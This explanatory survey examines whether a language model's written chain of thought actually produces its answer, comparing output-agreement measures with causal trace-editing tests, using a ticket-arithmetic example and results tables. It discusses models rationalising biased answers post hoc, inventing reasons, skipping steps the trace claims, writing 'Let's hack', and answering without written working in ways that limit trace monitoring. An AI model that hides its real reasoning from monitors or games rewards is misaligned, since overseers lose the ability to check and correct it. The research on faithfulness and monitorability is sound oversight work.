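# Agreement Between Model Outputs and Causal Tests as Evidence That Written Reasoning Is Faithful

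## Written reasoning, faithfulness and the two kinds of evidence

A chain of thought, or trace, is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Researchers first obtained traces by prompting models with instructions such as "Let's think step by step", and found that this improved results on many problems. Developers now also train models, called reasoning models, to write long traces before answering or acting. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that this training rewards the final answer and does not supervise the trace directly, so it shapes the trace only through what the trace contributes to a good answer.

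Suppose a model is asked how much change is due when a buyer pays 50 for six tickets that cost 7 each. It writes the trace "7 x 6 = 42; 50 - 42 = 8" and then gives its final answer, 8. The trace may be a record of how the model got to 8, or the model may have got there some other way and written the trace alongside.

Both are possible because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token can depend on all the text before it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) splits the probability of an answer into two factors. In slightly simplified form, with the sum running over every trace t the model might write:

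P(answer | question) = Σₜ P(t | question) × P(answer | t, question)

P(t | question) is the chance that the model writes trace t, and P(answer | t, question) is the chance that it then gives a particular answer. The question appears in both factors because it is still in the model's context when the model answers. The model can base its answer on the trace, the question, or both.

### What faithfulness means

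A reasoning trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. This definition comes from earlier work on explanations of language-processing models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but does not reflect how the model reached its prediction may be the worst case, because the judge then trusts reasoning that never took place.

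Faithfulness also differs from accuracy. If the model writes "7 x 6 = 41; 50 - 41 = 9" and takes its answer, 9, from that line, the trace is faithful even though the answer is wrong. If it writes the correct working but answers 8 because it has memorised a near-identical exercise, the answer is right and the trace is plausible but unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that likewise distinguishes a correct argument for an answer from a description of how the model decided.

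Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that evaluators should not score faithfulness against correct answers, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can be as faithful as an explanation of a right one. They also said evaluators should not ask people whether an explanation looks right, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Finally, they argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation leaves something out (the ticket trace omits whatever the network does internally to multiply 7 by 6), so anyone who searches hard enough for a counterexample will find one. Evaluators can more usefully ask how faithful the explanations are for a given model, on a given kind of task or input.

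Whether traces are faithful matters in practice because people oversee AI systems partly by reading them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a typical arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often state their intentions outright, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor can catch such statements even if the trace is incomplete. But a trace with no sign of misbehavior is much less reassuring if the model reached its decision outside the trace. What a faithfulness test can show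 about monitoring depends on what the test changed and what it measured.

### The direct route

A graph with three arrows shows the possible influences among the question, the trace and the answer. One arrow runs from the question to the trace, because the model writes the trace in response to the question. Another runs from the trace to the answer. The third, the direct route, runs from the question to the answer without passing through the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the information that decides the answer travels through the trace and not by the direct route.

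Models cannot answer some questions without writing out intermediate steps. Korbak and colleagues derive this from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all advanced models. Information in a transformer moves up through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only as written text that the model reads back. A long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace. They call this a necessity to think out loud, as opposed to a propensity to do so on questions the model could answer without writing anything. Even when writing is necessary, the trace might contain harmless-looking steps and omit other relevant reasoning.

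Current models can answer the ticket question, and now much harder questions, without writing a trace. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests reached problems of about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining and reports that the better a base model predicts text, the more it can work out without a trace. Neither result shows that a model reached its answer without relying on its trace on any particular question where it wrote one, but both expand the set of questions on which it could have.

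### Observing and intervening

Observing a model means collecting what it produces and comparing the parts. On the ticket question, the trace ends in 8 and the answer is 8, so they agree. A model that read 42 in its trace and subtracted it from 50 would produce this output, but so would a model that computed 50 - 7 x 6 from the question and made no use of the trace. More questions of the same kind, such as nine tickets at 4 each, would not distinguish the two models, because both would give a matching trace and answer if they could do the arithmetic. A model samples its reasoning before its answer, but as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, that order does not make the reasoning a cause of the answer. They call reasoning post-hoc when the model had in effect fixed its conclusion before writing the reasoning.

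Intervening means changing one part of the process, holding the rest fixed and seeing what happens to the answer. In the ticket example, we can keep the question the same, change 42 to 40 wherever it appears in the trace, and cut the trace off just before its result, so that it reads "7 x 6 = 40; 50 - 40 =". We remove the old result, 8, because the model could otherwise copy it. If the model relies on the trace, it will now answer 10, but if it relies on the question, it will still answer 8.

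The probability of an answer to a given question when an experimenter sets the trace to t' is usually written P(answer | do(trace = t'), question). The do() comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and marks a value that the experimenter set rather than observed. If t' is the edited ticket trace, P(10 | do(trace = t'), question) is close to 1 for the model that relies on the trace and close to 0 for the model that relies on the question. An answer of 8 is harder to interpret than an answer of 10, because a model that reads the trace might also answer 8 if it recognises the 40 as an error and corrects it.

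Language models are a slightly unusual case for this notation because a standard transformer's answer depends only on the text before it. With the question fixed, a pasted trace affects the answer just as the same trace would if the model had written it. Intervention lets us test traces that the model hardly ever writes. A competent model will nearly always write 42 as the total for six tickets at 7 each, so we can learn little from its transcripts about how it would answer if the trace said 40. Pooling transcripts from many questions creates another problem, because the question influences both the trace and the answer. The two will then vary together even if neither affects the other.

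In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on a simple task close to the ticket problem, modular arithmetic of the form a x b - c (or + c). Each expression was followed by a written step that filled in the product, and then by the result. They call a model's reasoning stepwise if its result depends only on the written step, and skip-step if its result depends only on the original expression. Both habits predict every example in error-free training data, so a correct chain cannot show which one a model has learned, but replacing the product with a random number can. Models trained on clean data used the written step. Once errors in the written steps of the training data passed a threshold, models learned skip-step reasoning instead.

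Interventions can also separate the question's direct influence on the answer from the influence that passes through the trace (mediation). *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies Pearl's method for this. In the ticket question, an experimenter would first raise the price from 7 to 8 but keep the old trace, again without its result. If the answer changes to 2, that is a direct effect. The experimenter would then restore the price to 7 and insert the trace for a price of 8, "8 x 6 = 48; 50 - 48 =". If the answer changes to 2 this time, the effect came through the trace.

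Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used interventions to find out which arrows exist for a given model and task. They corrupted the trace, with random digits in mathematical steps and negated statements in logical ones, and measured the average change in accuracy:

E(Y | Z, do(X)) - E(Y | Z)

A separate test held the trace fixed and either reworded the instruction, which includes the question, or added a remark in favour of a wrong answer. Across 24 pairings of model and task, the tests found that only the trace affected the answer in four, only the instruction in five, and both in ten. They found no effect from either in the remaining five, but the instruction may still affect the answer directly in those pairings, since the rewording left the facts of the question intact.

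*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis from these 2023 models to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Corrupting R1's written steps significantly lowered its accuracy on all six tasks, compared with two of six for GPT-4. R1 lost 72% of its accuracy on addition but only 8% on a set of logic exam questions. R1 writes a long exploratory "thinking" passage before setting out these steps more tidily, and scrambling that passage while holding the steps fixed had almost no effect. The thinking may well have shaped the steps, but a test that holds the steps fixed cannot detect that.

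Wang and colleagues sort existing tests of faithfulness into consistency checking and intervention. An agreement measure compares two things the model produces and changes neither. In a causal test, researchers change something, often the text of the trace, and observe the answer. They can also replace the network's internal activations, which is called activation patching. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, class even trace-corruption tests as tests of self-consistency, because these too compare outputs without examining the model's internals. They are right about that limitation, but editing the ticket trace distinguishes two models that an agreement measure cannot, which seems reason enough to treat the two kinds of test separately.

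### Agreement and dependence

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran both agreement and causal tests on the same models. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from the trace, so every edit to the trace implies exactly one new answer. Their results and earlier ones include an example of each combination of outcomes. In the table below, the rows give the agreement result and the columns give the causal test result.

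| | Answer depends on the trace | Answer does not depend on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace and answer agree** | Bao and colleagues: GPT-3.5 on school word problems. No mismatches in a hand-checked sample; corrupting the trace cuts accuracy from 74% to 2%. | Somov and colleagues: Qwen3-235B predicting program outputs. 74% of answers match its own trace; 16% match both before and after an edit. |
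| **Trace and answer disagree** | Lanham and colleagues: a percentage problem. The edited trace computes 6%; the answer moves from 7.2% to 4.67%. | Bao and colleagues: GPT-3.5 on addition. Over 60% of wrong traces precede a right answer; corrupting the trace moves accuracy only from 78% to 76%. |

Dependence comes in degrees, which the columns simplify. In the program task, Qwen3-235B wrote out each variable's value line by line before predicting the program's output. Somov and colleagues then changed one value and worked out the output that should follow. The model seldom gave that output, so it was not following the edited trace. The edit may still have had some effect, since an answer can also change to a value that is neither the original nor the expected one. Somov and colleagues describe such traces as context that influences the answer without reliably controlling it.

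The percentage problem is a single multiple-choice question, which the model first answered correctly with 7.2%. After Lanham and colleagues planted a mistake, the rest of the trace led to 6%, which was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. They describe this as choosing the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The edit changed the answer, but the new answer does not follow from the calculation.

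On addition, GPT-4 had an even wider mismatch than GPT-3.5, with 74% of its wrong traces preceding a correct sum. DeepSeek-R1 had heavy losses on addition, which put it in the other column, so each cell applies only to one model on one task.

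## Measures that check whether outputs agree

The rows of the table above use one measure of agreement, which is whether the final answer is the one the trace implies. Researchers also compare answers with and without a trace, answers to logically linked questions, answers from repeated samples, the input words that influence an answer and those that influence its explanation, and the internal features active in two runs.

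Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form for consistency checks. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the model's outputs, y₁ and y₂. If some relation R holds between the inputs, then some relation S should hold between the outputs:

φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] - 1

The bracketed term is 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it fails, so φ is 0 for a consistent pair and -1 for an inconsistent one. In the ticket example, R could be "x₂ rewords x₁" and S "the answers are equal", or R could be "the buyer in x₂ pays 10 more" and S "the second answer is 10 higher". Because neither check uses the correct answer, testers can run both on questions nobody has solved, but a model that replies 8 to everything always passes the rewording check.

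| Measure | What it compares | Model runs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-answer agreement | The answer the trace implies and the answer given | 1 per question, plus a scoring rule or judge | Trace and answer |
| With and without the trace | Two answers to one question | 2 per question | Answers |
| Linked questions | Answers to questions that constrain each other | At least 2 per pair, usually more | Answers |
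| Repeated samples | Answers that follow different traces for one question | Typically 5 to 40 per question | Answers |
| Input contributions (CC-SHAP) | The weight of each input word in the answer and in the explanation | About 2 per input token | Token probabilities |
| Feature overlap | Internal features at the answer, with and without the trace | 2 per question, plus a trained feature extractor | Model weights |

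The first four measures need only text, so outsiders can run them on closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. Trace edits are harder to run on closed models. Han, Lee and Do (2026) built the benchmark *RFEval* on such edits and limited their main results to 12 open models, because closed services often check that the reasoning text is unaltered. They also tried pasting altered reasoning into the conversation, but the models often treated it as the user's writing.

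### The trace and its answer

Trace-answer agreement is the share of outputs in which the two match:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(tᵢ) = aᵢ]

Here aᵢ is the answer given on question i, and f maps the trace tᵢ to the answer it implies. For the ticket trace, f can be a short program that returns the last number. A fixed rule like this, or like those in Somov and colleagues' tasks, takes almost no computation and requires no interpretation.

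Most traces are prose, and for these f is usually a second language model acting as a judge. Han and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, any explanation after it, and the final answer, and record which answer each part supported (its "stance"). An output is consistent if every part keeps the stance of the text before it or identifies the specific step it rejects. For example, if a trace reaches 9 and the model then answers 8, the output passes only if the model points out the mistake, such as a wrong subtraction. The judge scored 0.952 out of 1 against human annotators on recognising stances. Inconsistency was comparatively rare in unedited outputs.

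A third way to score a trace is to hide its answer and have a model continue it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) applies this to traces written to explain students' wrong answers. The model is told to follow the student's logic without correcting it, and the score is the share of cases in which it reaches the student's answer. The paper separately counts the misses in which the model reaches the correct answer. This distinction is useful because the model can see the problem as well as the trace. If it completes "7 x 6 = 41; 50 - 41 =" with 8 instead of 9, it has corrected the student's mistake, so the miss is due to the model and not the trace.

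Disagreement can be common on tasks that are hard for models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classifies all 697 sampled traces that accompanied a wrong answer on counting tasks. In 434 of them (62%), the number given could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces contradicted the answer. Others broke off early, described counting without doing any, or endorsed a number that had appeared before the counting began. A trace that breaks off implies no answer, so a scorer has to decide whether to count it as a disagreement or leave it out. The 62% applies only to wrong answers, so it is little evidence of how often correct counts lack support.

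If the scoring is right, a mismatch is fairly strong evidence that the trace doesn't fully explain the answer. If a model's trace leads to 9 but it answers 8, it did not get the 8 by following the trace to its end. Something the trace leaves out contributed, possibly the direct route.

### Answers with and without the trace

Here the tester asks each question twice, once with room for reasoning and once for the answer alone. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, write the measure as

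same-answer rate = (1/|D|) Σₓ 1[NoCoT(x) = CoT(x)]

where D is the set of questions and NoCoT(x) and CoT(x) are the answers without and with a trace. The measure borders on a causal test, since asking for no trace resembles do(trace = nothing), and the truncation test that Lanham and colleagues ran includes an empty trace. It belongs with the agreement measures because testers usually change the instruction too, so more than the trace differs between the runs. A closed model needs to return only its two answers, although the tester has to be sure that it did no hidden reasoning before the second.

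Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning was post-hoc. They saw no strong reason to expect post-hoc reasoning to be faithful, though they noted that it can be. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) turned this interpretation into a score that marks a trace as faithful if the answer changes and unfaithful otherwise.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested faithfulness only on questions where the two answers agreed, to avoid confusing it with the improvement that reasoning brings. By Mehta's score, every trace they kept would count as unfaithful.

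The disagreement is about what the trace is supposed to explain. Suppose a model answers 8 to the ticket question both with and without a trace. If the trace is supposed to explain a decision the model would have made anyway, agreement is a minimum requirement, because a trace that led to 10 could not explain an answer of 8. If the trace is supposed to be how the model reached its answer, agreement suggests that the model did not need the trace, though it may still have used it.

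The rate also depends heavily on accuracy. If a model answers a share p of questions correctly with a trace and a share q without, and each question has one right answer, then the two answers must agree on at least a share p + q - 1 of the questions. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored 96% on easy school science questions both with and without a trace, so its answers had to match on at least 92% of them, however it used its traces. On algebra problems it scored 43% with a trace and 28% without, so accuracy alone doesn't guarantee any agreement.

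Weak models can also produce high agreement because some favour one letter in multiple-choice questions and pick it with or without a trace. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and asked again without a trace. They then divided the same-answer rate by the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter as before. A model that always picks A has a value of 1 for both, so its score is 1. With four options, a model that chooses by content keeps its letter only about a quarter of the time, so a same-answer rate near 1 becomes a score near 4. The correction therefore makes weak models look less unfaithful relative to strong ones.

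The corrected score correlated strongly with accuracy across the models and benchmarks the researchers tested, with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.025 for the raw rate. They doubted that a measure so strongly correlated with accuracy could be very informative about faithfulness. Some of the correlation probably comes from the divisor, which shrinks as a model gets better at following the content of the options.

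*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) points to another confounder, the strength of the model's initial belief. Answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model already strongly favoured one option, but unfaithful traces were more likely where its beliefs were weak. If this holds generally, unchanged answers are a poor way to identify unfaithful traces. A changed answer is easier to interpret because it suggests that writing the trace affected the answer, although the change of instruction or random variation between runs could also explain it.

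### Logically linked questions

The answer to one question can determine the answer to another. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons and their reversals. A model that answers Yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" has contradicted itself. In the general form above, R is "x₂ reverses x₁" and S is "one answer is Yes and the other is No".

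They built such pairs from facts about subjects such as places, people, books and films, then removed pairs that were ambiguous or where the same answer could be right for both questions, leaving 4,834. Each of 15 models from six developers answered every question ten times, with reasoning, giving 96,680 responses per model. A judge model labelled each response Yes, No or unknown.

One contradiction could be chance, so they flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

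- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, such as comparisons of book length, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 percentage points from an even split.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The accuracy gap detects a bias toward one answer. A model that always says Yes scores 100% on one question and 0% on its reverse. A model that guesses scores about 50% on both, and a model that has the fact backwards scores 0% on both, so neither shows a large gap.

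The models dated from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 6.54%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.14% (seven pairs) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget, at 0.04% (two pairs). Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84%.

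In one flagged pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned about hemispheres and correctly said No in 198 of 200 responses. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly said No in 126 of 200. In one of these incorrect responses, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, so a reader has to compare them to notice the change of standard.

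The results held up under several checks. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at different levels of sampling randomness, and a stronger judge agreed with the original on 99.3% of responses. For the eight models with the lowest rates, the researchers drew many more responses per question, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified. Ambiguous wording remains a concern, although better filtering had already lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the final questions are still ambiguous. This is well below GPT-4o-mini's rate but above R1's, so the lowest rates are best read as "close to zero".

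Refusals can also hide inconsistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a budget of 64,000 reasoning tokens than with 1,024. It gave at least one "unknown" response on 27.1% of questions with the smaller budget, often for lack of information, and on 6.5% with the larger one. With the larger budget, it sometimes invented reasons to answer Yes or No.

It is less certain whether the traces in a flagged pair are unfaithful. Arcuschin and colleagues think the phrasing of a question often biases a model towards an answer, which it then argues for. They found signs of this bias inside the network before the reasoning began. They also acknowledge that different wording might instead make the model recall different facts. For example, a model might recall one release date for a film when asked one question and a different date when asked the reverse, and actually base each answer on the date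 it recalled. Both traces would then be faithful, even though they conflict.

Across the models with enough pairs to analyse, a median of 52% of flagged pairs had the model citing different facts but making the same argument. In a median of 18%, the model cited the same facts both times but argued differently, which faulty recall cannot explain. The paper notes that the errors in the first group were also selective, since the model gave the correct value for one question and a wrong value for its reverse.

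In a second experiment, they compared a model's written reasoning with its own later assessment of it. They collected correct solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and looked for plainly illogical steps that the model did not acknowledge. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every exponent n for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then ruled out every n from 2 upwards by citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that does not appear in the trace. When DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed their own flagged steps in a fresh conversation, they classed them as clearly illogical. Checking only the final line would not have caught these steps, because the trace and the answer give the same result.

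### Repeated samples of one question

"Self-consistency" originally meant something else. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used the term for a way of improving accuracy. The model answers the same question m times, with some randomness so that the traces differ, and the most common answer wins:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

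Taking the most common answer from 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of the m sampled answers aᵢ that match the most common answer â, (1/m) Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = â), can serve as an agreement measure. If five samples give 72, 72, 62, 72 and 72, the share is 0.8.

The vote discards the traces. It estimates which answer has the highest total probability after summing over all the traces the model might write, as in the equation for P(answer | question) in the previous section. Low agreement therefore shows that the model is unsure, or that its answer depends on which trace it happens to write. High agreement is consistent with both a model whose varied traces are all sound and a model that takes its answer from the question and writes a different trace each time. Anyone who can query a closed model can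 run the vote, at m times the price of a single answer.

Later authors broadened the term "self-consistency". Parcalabescu and Frank use it for nearly every existing test of faithfulness, and Pres and colleagues use it for any relation that should hold between outputs. Calling a model "self-consistent" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

Mehta asked whether taking more samples also makes the reasoning more faithful. He ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 GSM8K problems, with 1, 5 and 20 samples per problem. His faithfulness score was the share of reasoning traces whose answer differed from the answer the model gave without one.

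| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several lines of reasoning. This is hard to accept because the samples are independent, so a model writing its fifth trace cannot see the other four. The score also rates each trace separately, so taking more samples should make the average more precise without raising or lowering it. The jump from 0.270 to 0.891 more likely comes from the experiment itself, perhaps from how the software extracted answers from the text. The accuracy figures are also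 suspicious, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got only 78% on school problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered almost perfectly. The study gives little reason to think that voting changes faithfulness in either direction.

### Input words behind the answer and the explanation

The measures so far compare what a model writes. Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP instead compares the parts of the input that mattered for the model's answer with those that mattered for its explanation. It works for reasoning traces and for explanations written after the answer.

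The method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result fairly among the players who contributed to it. Here the players are the N words (strictly, tokens) of the input, and the result, val, is the probability that the model gives to a particular output. The Shapley value of word j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (N - |S| - 1)! / N!] × [val(S ∪ {j}) - val(S)]

where S runs over every subset of the other words. To get val(S), the tester hides all the words outside S and reads off the probability of the output. Each term measures how much that probability rises when word j joins the visible words, and the weights average this over every order in which the words could appear.

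In a hypothetical example, a model answers 42 to the three-word input "seven times six". The probability of 42 is 0 unless both numbers are visible, 0.6 if only "times" is hidden, and 0.9 if nothing is hidden. The only non-zero term for "times" adds it when both numbers are already visible. This term has a weight of 1/3, so the value of "times" is (0.9 - 0.6)/3 = 0.1. For "seven", one term adds it to "six" alone, with a weight of 1/6, and another adds it to "times" and "six", with a weight of 1/3. Its value is therefore 0.6/6 + 0.9/3 = 0.4, and "six" has the same value by symmetry. The three values add up to 0.9, the full rise in probability when all the words are revealed.

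Normalisation then divides each value by the sum of the absolute values. This puts outputs with high and low probabilities on the same scale and keeps the minus sign on any word that made the output less likely. For the answer, the ratios are 0.44, 0.11 and 0.44.

An explanation has many words, so the tester repeats the calculation for each one and averages the ratios. Suppose we use only the first two words of an explanation, "Multiplying seven". "Multiplying" depends mostly on "times". For the explanation's "seven", let the Shapley values be 0.30, 0.05 and -0.15. The last is negative because "six" was an alternative to "seven" in that position. The absolute values sum to 0.50, which gives the third row below.

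| | seven | times | six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, "42" | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Explanation, "Multiplying" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Explanation, "seven" | 0.60 | 0.10 | -0.30 |
| Explanation, average | 0.35 | 0.45 | -0.10 |

CC-SHAP is the cosine of the angle between the answer's row, c, and the explanation's average row, e:

CC-SHAP = (c · e) / (‖c‖ ‖e‖) = 0.161 / (0.638 × 0.579) ≈ 0.44

A score of 1 means the input words mattered in the same proportions for both, 0 means the two patterns are unrelated, and -1 means they are opposite.

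Parcalabescu and Frank argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the input contributes to it in a similar way as to the answer. The example gives some reason for caution, because its explanation is a reasonable start but scores well below 1, mostly because "times" contributes more to naming the operation than to computing the product. A low score shows that the input contributed differently to the answer and the explanation. The explanation may leave out what drove the answer, or explaining may just be a different task from answering. Low scores were also normal in practice, with averages for 11 open models ranging from -0.21 to 0.35 for traces on three of the paper's tasks.

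The number of subsets doubles with each extra word, so CC-SHAP samples only about two per input token. Even so, one example takes around four minutes. CC-SHAP doesn't need access to the weights, but it does need token probabilities, which closed services often withhold. If a service provides them, an outsider can run the measure but must pay for the many extra calls.

### Internal features with and without the trace

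Wang, Wang and colleagues moved the comparison inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes a model's internal activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. They ran the model on a question with and without its trace, and recorded the features at the point where it gives its answer. Call the two lists of feature strengths d (direct) and r (with reasoning), and the sets of active features D and R. The three measures are

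cosine = (d · r) / (‖d‖ ‖r‖)

Jaccard = |D ∩ R| / |D ∪ R|

recall = Σ_{i∈D} rᵢ / Σ_{i∈D} dᵢ

Suppose there are only three features, with strengths of 4, 2 and 0 in the direct run and 3, 0 and 4 in the run with reasoning. The cosine similarity is 12/(4.47 × 5) = 0.54. Jaccard similarity ignores strength. One feature is active in both runs and three are active in at least one, so it is 1/3. Recall is the share of the direct run's activity that reappears in the run with reasoning, which is 3/6 = 0.5.

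Overlap was generally high across five open models of up to 9 billion parameters, but it only weakly predicted how much removing the shared features affected the answer. Low overlap would show that the model was in a different internal state when it answered after reasoning, but not necessarily that the trace was unfaithful. A model that computes 8 directly has to represent the calculation, whereas a model that has just written "50 - 42 = 8" may only need to copy the last number. The second model relies completely on its trace but could still score low, because the measure treats the direct answer as the standard the trace should resemble.

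Outsiders cannot run this comparison on a closed model because it requires the internal activations and an autoencoder trained on them. A developer could run it on its own models. If a suitable autoencoder has already been published, as with the five models here, the only remaining steps are generating the trace and passing the text through the network twice, which takes little compute.

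## Whether agreement shows that the reasoning was used

A monitor reads a reasoning trace that ends in 8, sees that the model answered 8, and concludes that the trace produced the answer. This conclusion assumes that the trace implies 8 and that the answer probably would not have matched if the model had reached it another way. Counting every mismatch as unfaithful also requires assuming that a trace always agrees with the answer it produces.

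A judge model may reach the answer even when the trace does not imply it. If the ticket trace says only "find the total cost and subtract it from the payment", a judge that can see the question could still get 8, but only by solving the problem itself. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, check for this by deleting the answer from the trace and asking a verifier model for it twice, once with the question in view and once with the trace alone. The trace passes if the verifier gives the same answer both times. They call the test permissive because a trace can pass without containing every step. They also point out that a trace can be easy to verify but have no effect on the answer, and that a model can depend heavily on a trace too vague for anyone else to follow.

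Even when the trace clearly implies the answer, a match is informative only if the model would seldom produce one without using the trace. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

P(used | match) / P(not used | match) = [P(used) / P(not used)] × [P(match | used) / P(match | not used)]

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time without a trace, and its traces also reach the right answer 95% of the time. Both are right at least 90% of the time, so a model that ignored its trace would still match it at least that often. If a model that uses its trace always matches it, a match is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely when the model uses its trace as when it ignores it. Someone who was 50% confident that the model used its trace should be at most 53% confident after seeing a match.

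Suppose instead that the question is hard, and the model answers it correctly only 10% of the time without a trace, although its traces still reach the right answer 95% of the time. If the model ignores the trace, its answer can match the trace's only when both are right (at most 10% of the time) or the trace is wrong (5%). A match therefore raises confidence that the model used the trace from 50% to at least 87%. This assumes that a model that writes a trace but ignores it is still right only 10% of the time, which may not hold because the extra text may give it room for more internal computation.

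A model could also choose an answer first and then write a trace to fit it, so the two would always match. On the hard question, its traces would be right only about 10% of the time, which would reveal this, but on the easy question nothing would look unusual.

### Stepwise and skip-step reasoning

The modular arithmetic on which Wang and colleagues trained small transformers is simple enough for a proof. Each chain has a problem, a written step and an answer, e₁ → e₂ → e₃. Numbers wrap round after 96, so one correct chain is

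2 × 9 - 19 → 18 - 19 → 96

Let f₁ turn a problem e₁ into its correct written step, and let f₂ turn a written step e₂ into its result. The correct answer to the problem is then f(e₁) = f₂(f₁(e₁)). A perfectly stepwise model answers f₂(e₂) for every possible e₁ and e₂, and a perfectly skip-step model answers f(e₁).

| Written step after "2 × 9 - 19" | Stepwise model answers | Skip-step model answers |
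|---|---|---|
| 18 - 19 (correct) | 96 | 96 |
| 40 - 19 (set by the experimenter) | 21 | 96 |

Wang and colleagues call a model perfectly faithful under intervention if it is stepwise and always writes the correct step. Such a model must be consistent. Given e₁, it writes f₁(e₁) and then answers f₂(f₁(e₁)), so the step and the answer both match the correct chain. But a consistent model need not be perfectly faithful under intervention. For example, a model could write f₁(e₁) but answer f(e₁) regardless of the written step. All its chains would be correct, but replacing the step would never change its answer.

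Because a pasted trace affects the answer just as a written one does, the agreement rate for a single question is already a causal quantity:

agreement = Σₜ P(t | question) × P(f(t) | do(trace = t), question)

Here f(t) is the answer that trace t implies. The sum gives weight only to traces that the model writes. In the arithmetic task, the product could take 97 values, but if the model never errs, we observe its behaviour at only one of them. To conclude from agreement that the model uses its trace, we must assume that it would behave the same way at the other 96.

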